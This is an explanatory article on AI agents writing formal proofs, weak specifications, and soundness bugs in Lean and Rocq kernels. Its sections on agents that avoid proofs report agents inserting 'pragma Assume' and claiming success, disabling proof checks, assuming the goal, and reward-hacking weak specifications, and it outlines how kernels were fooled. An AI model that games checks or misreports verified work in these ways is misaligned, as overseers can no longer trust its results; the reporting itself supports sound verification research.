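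*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access or other undefined behavior, so these errors count as crashes. The pipeline then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux processes, and automatically generates the theorem to be proved. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

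The theorem is that the program finishes normally for every input below the limit, whatever the modeled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. Some harnesses also check the program's results, for instance that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. For those harnesses, the theorem also covers the property being checked.

If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program. The agent could exploit this by patching the program to exit immediately, since such a program never crashes. The developers therefore penalize patches, reward the agent for proving which inputs a patch affects, and log and audit every patch. The guarantee covers only the patched library, so users of the old version don't benefit until its maintainers adopt the patch.

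The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* gives some examples. In one library, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 megabytes, with more than 2 gigabytes of memory in use. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that large because each one takes so long to run. A proof avoids this problem because it doesn't run the inputs.

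Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. A typical proof has around 600,000 lines, three times as many as the original proof of seL4. Proofs about machine code are long because they have to account for every instruction, so their length is a poor measure of how strong the results are. The property proved here, that one test never fails, is much simpler than seL4's full specification.

Anthropic concedes that the proofs don't make the libraries free of bugs, and that they apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs that are statically linked (they contain all the library code they need) and run on the modeled version of Linux. Most people run these libraries on Intel or ARM processors, often in programs with several threads, so the proofs don't cover the copies they use. The bugs still matter to them, because a fault in the source code usually affects every processor. Outsiders can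 recheck only some of the results, since Lim and colleagues count just 32 libraries with published proofs, about a quarter of the total.

Their main objection is that a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way. In their invented example, a library reads data in pieces from a 64-byte source. Its read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it limits the request to the total size. The harness reads once, starting at byte 0, where the two limits are the same, so the theorem is true. But ordinary programs routinely read files in several pieces, and one that reads 40 bytes and then another 40 gets bytes 40 to 79 on the second read, the last 16 of which lie outside the data.

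Across 29 of the 32 libraries, the harnesses called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. In cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, they called 6.5%. These figures somewhat understate how much code the proofs cover, because they leave out functions that the libraries call internally. Still, the harnesses never directly called most of the functions that an ordinary program might call.

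Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write broader harnesses, which treat the input bytes as instructions for any legal sequence of calls and reach 89.3% of the functions. Nobody has proved these harnesses safe yet. That will be harder, because a proof about one read can follow the program step by step, while a proof about any number of reads needs an invariant that every call preserves. Here, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. The faulty library breaks it on the second read, so an attempted proof would expose the bug.

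### From Rust to Lean, lemma by lemma

Proofs about source code can be shorter and establish more. Several projects use Aeneas, a tool that translates safe Rust into Lean. Rust's borrowing rules let Aeneas turn a function that changes memory into a Lean function that returns the new value. The same rules would have prevented the third error in the example above. Aeneas also makes failure an explicit result. If a Rust function adds two 32-bit numbers, the Lean version returns either the sum or an overflow error, and the proof has to rule out the error.

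Runtime Verification built a pipeline of this kind with the Ethereum Foundation. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that it takes the cryptographic libraries behind zero-knowledge virtual machines and compares their Rust code with a mathematical specification in Lean. One important operation is a folding step, which shortens a polynomial f with the help of a random number r. For each x, it computes:

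> (f(x) + f(−x)) / 2 + r · (f(x) − f(−x)) / (2x)

If f(x) = 3 + 5x, x = 2 and r = 10, then f(2) is 13 and f(−2) is −7, so the first part is 3, the second is 10 · 5, and the result is 53. This combines the two coefficients, 3 and 5, into the single number 3 + 10 · 5. The real code works with remainders modulo a large prime. According to Runtime Verification, a bug in one folding step can silently invalidate every proof the virtual machine produces.

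A proof about this step can consist of lemmas, smaller theorems that later ones build on. The first would show that the Rust code adds, multiplies and divides correctly modulo the prime. The second would show that the folding function computes the formula, using only the statement of the first. The third, which is pure algebra, would show that the formula combines the coefficients as intended. If a programmer later finds a faster way to multiply, only the first lemma needs a new proof.

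Lemmas also suit AI systems because the checker can accept them one at a time. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, and a model has a 50% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. It would prove all ten together in about one of every 1,024 attempts. If it keeps every lemma that passes, it needs about two attempts per lemma, or 20 in total. The model can still get stuck trying to prove a false lemma. Mistral's prover, Leanstral, therefore tries to disprove any property it fails to prove. If it succeeds, either the code or the specification is wrong.

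AI agents have autonomously written proofs for production code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust. The proofs establish functional correctness as well as safety. The agents also helped translate the cryptographic standards into Lean, but experts still had to design and review the translation.

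Other projects divide the work in much the same way. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), Claude and Codex agents wrote most of a refinement proof for a multicore processor. The researchers sketched each result, agreed on a plan with an agent, and had to approve any change to the hardware design or the specification. For one task, they reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people worked with Claude on the theorem statements and key definitions, and Claude then wrote the proofs largely on its own.

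AI systems needed more human direction in the early days of coding agents, when Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager".

Few figures exist for the labor saved, and they come mostly from companies that sell verification. Theorem, one such company, translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean with about 2 person-days of work, and estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years. The saving is probably large even if that estimate is too high. But most software doesn't come with clear statements the way a textbook does.

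### What the benchmarks score

A benchmark that supplies the specification tests only part of the job. Three benchmarks from 2025 divide the task differently:

| Benchmark | Specification | What counts as success | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 12,504 tasks | given | code that the checker accepts as meeting the specification | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Verina, 189 tasks in Lean | given or written by the model, depending on the test | separate scores for code, specification and proof | 61.4% for code, 51.0% for specifications, 3.6% for proofs |
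| CLEVER, 161 tasks in Lean | written by the model | a specification provably equivalent to a hidden one, plus code with a proof | 1 task |

Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust) use SMT solvers, which find many of the proof steps automatically. In Lean, the model has to supply more of them, which probably explains much of the gap. The Verina scores are from the benchmark's first version and are based on a single attempt at each task, whereas in real projects a model can try again after an error.

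All three sets of scores are poor guides to what current models can do, since models have now written proofs thousands of times longer than any in these benchmarks. The tasks also mostly involve short, self-contained functions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can verify a program as large as a browser.

Anthropic tested how much it helps a model to know what to prove in a newer experiment. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of projects with 21 known logic bugs. To show that it had found a bug, the model had to submit an input that made the faulty and repaired programs behave differently. In one method, the model attempted an informal correctness proof, which no proof assistant checks. It found 8 bugs this way when it had to infer the program's rules from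 the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. With ordinary code review, supplying the rule raised the total from 11 to 20. Some newer models remembered many of the older bugs from training, but memory can't easily explain the improvement, because the model and the bugs were the same in both conditions.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a test of scale

The program in the first section that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem now has the proof it needed, at least in principle. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, choosing their next tasks from a shared graph of what depended on what, and a researcher gave occasional high-level instructions. Earlier attempts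 had failed because the agents lost track of the project. (Anthropic calls this the largest Lean proof ever constructed, but a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).)

The agents produced about six billion tokens, the pieces of words that models write. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, that would cost $150,000, or about $5 per theorem, not counting the text the agents read. Size alone is therefore no longer a reason to think a verification project is out of reach.

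Software is harder in other ways, because most programs have no short, fixed statement of what to prove. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, and the statement hasn't changed since 1637. Anthropic could confirm that Claude had proved the right theorem by comparing the statement it proved with the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. For software, Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to write down how the application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

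Requirements also change. If a company decides that `store` should shorten long messages instead of refusing them, the old theorem becomes irrelevant, as does any proof about a caller that relied on getting −1.

Programs interact with the world outside them, too. A function that saves a file depends on the operating system, and the disk may be full or the power may fail halfway through. A proof needs a model of all this, and the model may be wrong. Most programs also call libraries that have no formal specification, so the agent has to verify each library, write a model of it, or assume that it behaves well. In lean-zip, the fault that could corrupt memory was in the runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct.

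### Kleppmann's forecast, a year later

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. He argued that AI would make proofs much cheaper, and that AI-written code would need proofs so that people could skip reviewing it. He expected that writing the specification would become the hard part, and that the last obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would take time to realize that the methods had become practical.

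The first part of the forecast looks right so far. A year ago, nobody had published anything like machine-checked proofs for 123 existing libraries. Start-ups such as &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence are now trying to sell verification by AI.

Adoption is much less advanced. The projects described here come from AI companies, verification specialists, and teams that work on cryptography, blockchains or processors, where proofs were already relatively common. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's version of WireGuard, a program for private network connections. The project aims partly to show that AI-assisted verification works at commercial speed on critical infrastructure, which suggests that the industry is not yet convinced. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names three barriers: missing tools, high costs,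 and verified code that nobody adopts. AI helps most with costs. It can do less about adoption, because users may prefer a faster or more familiar library.

Upkeep could also take a lot of work. According to Runtime Verification's *The risk of open source code*, Signal reruns the proofs for its newer encryption protocols every time the code changes. This works as long as the old proof still fits the new code. The OSS-Verify theorems are about one exact program, so even a new version of the compiler requires a new theorem. An agent can repair the proof, but if a library has ten releases a year and each requires redoing a tenth of the work, upkeep takes as much work every year as the first proof did. A person is unlikely to repair a 600,000-line proof by hand, so the maintainers would also depend on access to a capable model.

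The checker itself can be too slow. In proof-carrying code, the host had to trust the generator that turned a program into proof obligations. Running the generator inside a proof assistant removes the need for that trust, because the assistant's kernel checks the generator's work. But Lean FRO acknowledged in June 2026 that this approach "has not scaled so far", in Lean or in Rocq. OSS-Verify shows that large proofs about machine code are possible, but reducing the resources they require is still one of the project's goals.

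Kleppmann also mentions a reason for the slow adoption that cheaper proofs don't remove. Users usually suffer the harm from bugs, so developers gain little by preventing them. Proof-carrying code had the same problem in the 1990s. A proof that costs a few hundred dollars is easier to justify than one that takes 20 person-years, but many developers will still go without proofs unless their customers ask for them.

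## Who checks that the specification says the right thing?

A customer who asks for a proof also has to ask what it proves, because a checker can confirm that a program meets its specification but not that the specification describes what the customer wanted.

Take a function that receives a list of numbers, a, and returns a sorted list, r. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order:

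> for all positions i < j in r, r[i] ≤ r[j]

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. Requiring r to be as long as a doesn't help much, since the function could then turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. Requiring instead that both lists contain the same values still allows [1, 3], which has lost a 3. The missing clause has to count:

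> for every value v, r contains v exactly as often as a does

With both clauses, [1, 3, 3] is the only permitted result. The specification can still be too weak if the list holds records instead of numbers. A function that sorts payments by date could satisfy it and still put a withdrawal before the deposit it depends on, if both were made on the same day.

Preconditions can also be too restrictive. If the precondition allows only lists without repeated values, a function that mishandles [3, 1, 3] can still have a valid proof. If no list satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification.

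### Security software written and proved by agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes what happened when AI agents wrote security software along with its specifications and proofs. Philipp works for secunet, a German security company. The agents used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada for software that must not fail. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns code and specifications into proof obligations, which it passes to SMT solvers.

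The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote cryptographic routines, several network protocols, a certificate authority and a messaging client. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for them. The finished collection has 77,700 lines, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. (These totals include a 1,800-line hash map, a kind of lookup table, that a person wrote and specified.)

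Philipp estimates that verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as many hours of human work as supervising agents on a comparable task. The estimate is based on one module, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar version, while the agents needed about six hours of supervision. Counting review and the preparation of the agents' instructions lowers the ratio from 40 to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. Both versions were also proved only to be free of run-time errors, such as overflows or accesses outside an array, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

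The same is true of the other post-quantum schemes and all the network protocols. GNATprove established functional correctness for the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange, whose mathematics is simple enough to write down as a model. It also did so for the hash map and the code that parses certificates and web requests.

All the proofs succeeded despite two serious defects. One was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, which spreads a secret message over 64 numbers. The smallest version of the scheme puts two bits into each number, 128 in all, and the larger versions put in three or four. The agent's encoder always put in two. It never read or wrote outside its arrays, so the proof obligations were true. It passed the official test examples for the smallest version but failed those for the larger ones. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification,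 although it may be more accurate to say that nobody had specified what the encoder should compute.

The other defect was in the SSH login protocol. Once two machines share a secret K, they derive encryption keys by hashing K with H, a hash of their opening exchange, and X, a letter that identifies the key's purpose. The standard prescribes the order K, H, X, but the agent wrote K, X, H. The opening exchange succeeded because it doesn't use these keys, but decryption failed on the first encrypted packet when the program was run with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the program against itself would not have caught the mistake, because both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.

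Functional proofs also leave out running time, because they only relate a program's inputs to its outputs. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-character password and stops at the first difference. Its answer is always correct, but it takes slightly longer when more characters match before that difference. An attacker who can measure this finds the characters one at a time, in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of 256<sup>8</sup>. The HACL\* proofs cover leaks like this only because they include a separate rule about branches and memory addresses. Philipp used two timing-analysis tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and had the agents revise code that failed. These are tests, so they can miss leaks they don't trigger.

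### Agents that avoid the proof

While working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, the agent couldn't prove some of the obligations. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp added a rule against it to the agents' instructions. The agent later used another setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`, to exclude code from the proof in many places. Philipp couldn't simply ban that setting, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs it. He relies on the written rule and on human review. (A script could at least compare the excluded parts with an approved list.)

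Other pipelines have had the same problem. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes models that used `assume`, `admit` and similar keywords in Verus. In one example, the model assumed exactly the statement it was supposed to prove. The pipeline now checks whether the model has added such keywords or changed the specification.

Banning keywords doesn't help if the specification is too easy to satisfy. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on a model trained with the verifier's result as its reward. The model sometimes earned the full reward for code that the verifier correctly accepted but that didn't implement the intended algorithm. Some specifications were too weak, and others came with a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it.

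A model that writes its own specification can make it arbitrarily weak. *SpecRL* (2026) explains how training can encourage this. The requirement "ensures true" always verifies, so it can score higher than a serious specification whose proof fails. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for such empty requirements, but a check for "true" would not catch a sorting specification that omits only the requirement that each element appear as many times in the output as in the input.

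### Ways to test a specification

The simplest protection is to have a person review the specification and then freeze it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) uses a fixed specification in training and calculates the reward from data that the model can't fabricate. But freezing also preserves any mistake the reviewer missed. Sometimes a specification needs to change, as when the message-copying function needed a precondition about overlapping memory, so someone has to approve exceptions.

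Reviewers can also try a specification on examples before anyone writes a proof. For the input [3, 1, 3], a sorting specification should accept the output [1, 3, 3] and reject the empty list. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written specifications this way on 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Contestants submit inputs designed to break one another's programs, which gave the researchers many difficult cases.

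The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 58%. It would have scored 77% if the tests had checked only whether its specifications accepted what they should, so tests also need cases that a specification should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote wrong specifications for problems it could solve. Of 187 problems it had specified wrongly, it solved 153 when asked for ordinary code. Newer models are probably better at both writing specifications and programming.

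Examples miss some errors, too. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took specifications they had proved equivalent to a reference and made 943 changes, each strengthening or weakening a precondition or postcondition. Their examples detected 82% of all the changes and 334 of the 415 weakened postconditions, which can let wrong programs through. In one task, the researchers deleted the requirement N > 0, but the examples missed the change because every bad input in the test set also broke another requirement.

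Another way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. If someone makes a sorting function drop its last element and the checker still accepts it, the specification is missing something. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) had models annotate correct programs with assertions, which are statements that should hold at a certain point in the program. Many of the assertions were false on correct runs, or true but too weak to reject faulty versions of the program. Breaking the program tests the specification only against faults that someone thinks to introduce. A rejection also doesn't guarantee that the specification rules out the fault, because the checker may have failed to find a proof.

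Two people or models can also write the specification independently and have a prover check that each version implies the other. Suppose one version of a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, while the full version also requires it to contain the same elements as the input. The full version implies the other, but the reverse fails because returning [] for the input [3] gives an output that is in order but is missing the 3. The direction that fails shows which version is weaker.

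Wang and colleagues compared 7,081 AI-written specifications with references in this way. The verifier had accepted a program for each, but only 42.3% passed the comparison, the tests on examples and a check for empty requirements. Some of the rest may still be right, because a prover can fail to show that two specifications are equivalent even when they are. About 24% of the total had stronger evidence against them, usually a concrete example. The specifications came from old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

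The references had faults as well. The researchers picked 61 of the 762 for closer review and judged 36 possibly defective. People working independently can also make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. AI models trained on much the same text may share even more mistakes.

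For a whole system, the specification is often a simplified model, and the model has to match the real program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a test in which Claude had to model Etcd, a widely used database whose machines reach agreement through a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This can expose differences but doesn't prove that none remain.

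A person still has to read the specification, and small details are easy to miss. Tolmach and Klaus give the false claim "if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51". (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) An AI system translated it into Lean but declared x to be a natural number, which a reader would have to notice from one symbol in the declaration. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the condition is never met and the Lean version of the false claim has a valid proof.

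Other specifications look thorough but check nothing of interest. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* examines one that allows an import if it is signed or the policy accepts unsigned imports. The first property it checks is that an unsigned import fails if the policy doesn't accept unsigned ones. This only repeats the definition, so it would hold even if the definition were wrong.

Having a model check the specification isn't enough. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

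### Reading a claim of "formally verified"

In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had used Lean to verify "the correctness of the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The claim covered 62 RISC-V instructions. Gunton (2026) examined the theorems for the Ethereum Foundation in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, which is a good guide to reading such claims.

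Checking a specification starts with what the theorem concludes. To produce evidence that a program ran correctly, SP1 records each executed instruction as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. The theorem about addition states that if a row satisfies these equations and starts from the same state as the official RISC-V model, both end in the same state. This covers a single instruction, but for a whole program the rows must also fit together correctly, which the announcement listed as an assumption. The theorem rules out evidence for a wrong addition, but it doesn't guarantee that SP1 can produce evidence for every correct one.

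The axioms and conditions matter just as much. One of the four axioms is that an optional memory-protection feature is off, so the theorems don't cover SP1 with that feature on. The theorem about JALR, a jump instruction, had a more troublesome condition. JALR adds two numbers and sets the last bit of the sum to 0, but SP1 left out the second step. If the sum was 1,001, the program should have jumped to 1,000. SP1 kept 1,001, which failed its check that the address was divisible by 4. The theorem applied only when the original sum was divisible by 4, so it was true but didn't cover this case.

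The standard RISC-V test suite exposed this bug. According to Gunton, it could crash the part of SP1 that produces the evidence, but it couldn't make SP1 accept a false result. Succinct has fixed it. Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable. Between them, the two reviews found problems with 11 of the 62 instructions:

| Instructions | Problem |
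|---|---|
| SLTI, a comparison | the theorem assumes that one number is both 0 and 1, so it proves nothing |
| JALR | the theorem excludes some valid inputs |
| Six that load data from memory | the proofs are unfinished, and four of them also use the rules for loading a single byte instead of two or four |
| LUI, AUIPC and LD | there is no theorem |

The contradictory assumption in SLTI came from a copying error, and the instruction itself was implemented correctly. Nethermind's share of the work was also much more complete than the work as a whole, with sound proofs for 40 of its 41 instructions.

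Some of these problems are easy to look for. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder `sorry`. It won't warn about contradictory assumptions, but a reviewer can ask for one concrete case that satisfies all of them. No such case existed for SLTI. The reviewer should also ask which version of the program the proof covers. Gunton notes that the SP1 proofs don't record this.

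### Short specifications and false confidence

Many supporters of AI-written proofs accept that specifications can be wrong but expect them to be short enough to review. The sorting specification takes two lines, far fewer than most sorting programs. Philipp expects people to specify, review and choose the checker while agents do almost everything else. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, which reuses existing tests instead.

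The time and money needed for the proofs themselves are falling quickly. Inc. Russia reports that a researcher who has since joined the start-up &Truth used AI to verify Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar project had taken three specialists five months.

But specifications of larger systems can be long. The abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines in 2009, more than half the length of the kernel's C code. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI automate the specifications may get a false sense of security.

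Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, objects more broadly that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. He also says that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Without details of those faults, it is hard to know whether the specifications missed them or they were in unverified code. Wilson also has a commercial interest, since his company sells tests. Antithesis (2026) advertises them as a check on AI agents that may "attempt to cheat" by deleting tests. But the SP1 case supports his main point, because an ordinary test suite found a bug that the proofs had excluded by assumption.

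The danger of false confidence depends partly on what people use the proof for. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's tools, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Developers can confirm each bug in the real code, so finding bugs this way is useful even if the specification is incomplete. An incomplete specification does more harm when developers find no bugs through the proof and decide they no longer need tests or review.

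The main disagreement is therefore about whether people will read specifications carefully enough. Supporters are probably right that reading a specification usually takes less work than reading the code and its proof. But the SP1 theorems were public and mostly short, and about seven months passed before anyone reported that one of them proved nothing. Philipp had official test examples and independent programs to compare with, and he needed both. A company that orders an invoicing program usually has neither, so someone who knows how its invoices should work has to read the specification.

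## Can the proof checker itself be fooled?

A carefully reviewed specification gives no protection if the proof checker accepts a wrong proof. Proof checkers are programs, and they have bugs. In 2026, people using AI models found several bugs that let a proof assistant accept proofs of false statements.

### The case for a small kernel

Most of a proof assistant, including its proof-search tools, is outside the kernel, and bugs in those parts normally can't produce a false theorem. The kernel only checks proofs, so it can be small enough for experts to read in full. Others can also write a second kernel from scratch and compare the two.

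But a single fault in the kernel can make it useless. In logic, "false" names a statement that can't have a proof. If a kernel accepts a proof of "false", it will accept a proof of anything. Suppose it has accepted both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime". From "7 is prime" it follows that either 7 is prime or the function `store` never overflows its buffer. Since 7 is not prime, `store` never overflows. The same argument works for any statement about any program.

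A dishonest producer who knows of such a fault can give any program a proof that this version of the kernel will accept, so a consumer learns nothing when the kernel accepts one. Honest proofs are still correct, but the consumer has to recheck them with a repaired version to tell them from dishonest ones.

### Comparator and a second kernel

A Lean file can also contain programs, such as custom proof-search tools, that run while Lean processes the file. These programs run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can tamper with it. In December, Rute (2025) warned that AI systems might exploit Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable. Such proofs had been rare until then, and comparator, the tool meant to prevent them, was still in beta at best.

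Comparator starts from a theorem statement the consumer has written. It compiles the producer's file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then confirms that the proof matches the consumer's statement and uses only permitted axioms. A fresh copy of the kernel checks every step after the producer's programs have stopped running. According to Lean's *Comparator*, users can also check the proof with nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

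Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the second kernel reuses parts of the first, so that a bad proof accepted by one has a 10% chance of being accepted by the other, the chance rises to one in 10,000.

Neither figure applies to an attacker, who can run both kernels privately and keep trying. At these rates, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to fool the first kernel and another 1,000 to fool the second. If both tricks fit into one proof, the total is about 2,000 tries instead of a million, and that proof then fools both kernels every time. The second kernel still helps, because the attack needs a fault in each kernel and repairing either one stops it.

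### Seven bugs in Rocq and a false disproof in Lean

Before the best-known Lean cases, people using Claude had found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq. Claude writes the OSS-Verify proofs, which Rocq's kernel checks, so a model of the same family may be able to find both proofs and ways around the checker.

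With the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel, which didn't check one kind of definition for leftover variables. Lean's developers released a fix on July 22. According to Lean (2026), exploiting the fault required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The fault did not affect comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 3, for example, you get 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in almost a century. Kumar's proof had no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda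 accepted it.

The proof was wrong. skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan, who had also written about the faults around lean-zip, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

Two unrelated bugs made this possible. To process certain definitions, the official kernel builds a simplified copy, and one part of the definition could disappear from the copy before the kernel had checked its type. nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel didn't check. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't account for this kind of attack. Comparator didn't help, as Lean warned, because the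 bad proof was still there after the export.

nanoda's bug had been public knowledge, and its repair was about a week old, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. For users, the lesson is that a second kernel protects them only if they keep both up to date.

### The faults that followed

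After the Collatz case, the developers went over the kernel again. The notes for the August 10 release, Lean (2026), list three more soundness faults and one possible fault. One of the three also affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove "false", which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean (2026) describes the fixes in version 4.34.0, released on September 14.

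One bug was in the kernel's test of whether two expressions are equal. The test is sound but incomplete, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel cached earlier results and combined them, so its answer about A and C depended on what it had compared before. A carefully built input could therefore make two parts of one definition disagree. nanoda caught both known exploits.

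In another case, the kernel should have rejected an expression whose kind it couldn't determine, but it skipped a safety check instead. nanoda had the same fault and accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, did not.

The third fault was in Lean's runtime, where a counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected, but lean4lean uses it. So neither alternative kernel was clearly safe from all three faults.

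Having more kernels also helps less if one's code is based on another's. lean4lean had the July bug because it ported its code for those definitions from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that started as a copy of nanoda. The Arena runs many kernels on the same tests, some of which are false proofs that once fooled a kernel. Among these, *Test "level-imax-leq"* is based on an older fault in nanoda, and *Test "rec-missing-ih"* is based on the equality fault. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean now all reject the second. Such tests stop old faults from returning but don't reveal new ones.

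Lean's kernel also does more than a kernel has to. The July bug was in the part that sets up new data types. In Isabelle, the code that does this is outside the kernel and has to derive everything through it, so a mistake there can't produce a false theorem on its own. Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson, discusses the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but he points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

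Some proofs don't rely on the kernel alone. Lean can run compiled code to settle a step of a proof, which is much faster than having the kernel work through it, but the user then has to trust the compiler and the compiled functions as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. It exploited a bug that Trail of Bits had found with GPT-5.6 in a function that cuts text into pieces, not a bug in the kernel. According to Philipp, the proofs for Microsoft's SymCrypt library also use compiled code as a shortcut.

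The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, announced on November 20, depends heavily on these checks because nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organization that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The article argues that kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug. That is reasonable for accidental errors, although nanoda did share the September fault. A deliberate search for weaknesses can succeed even if the kernels have no bug in common.

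### A verification farm that distrusts its own parts

Solvers have the same problem on a larger scale, because many verification tools accept a solver's "unsatisfiable" answer without proof. Philipp responded with what he calls a verification farm, in which AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the rest.

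The threat model assumes that any agent may be wrong or may try to cheat. It might weaken a specification, insert an unproved assumption, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker or falsely report success. Philipp had seen some of this in his earlier work with agents. Solvers may also give wrong answers, and the translation from a program to a formula may contain errors. The farm doesn't defend against attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

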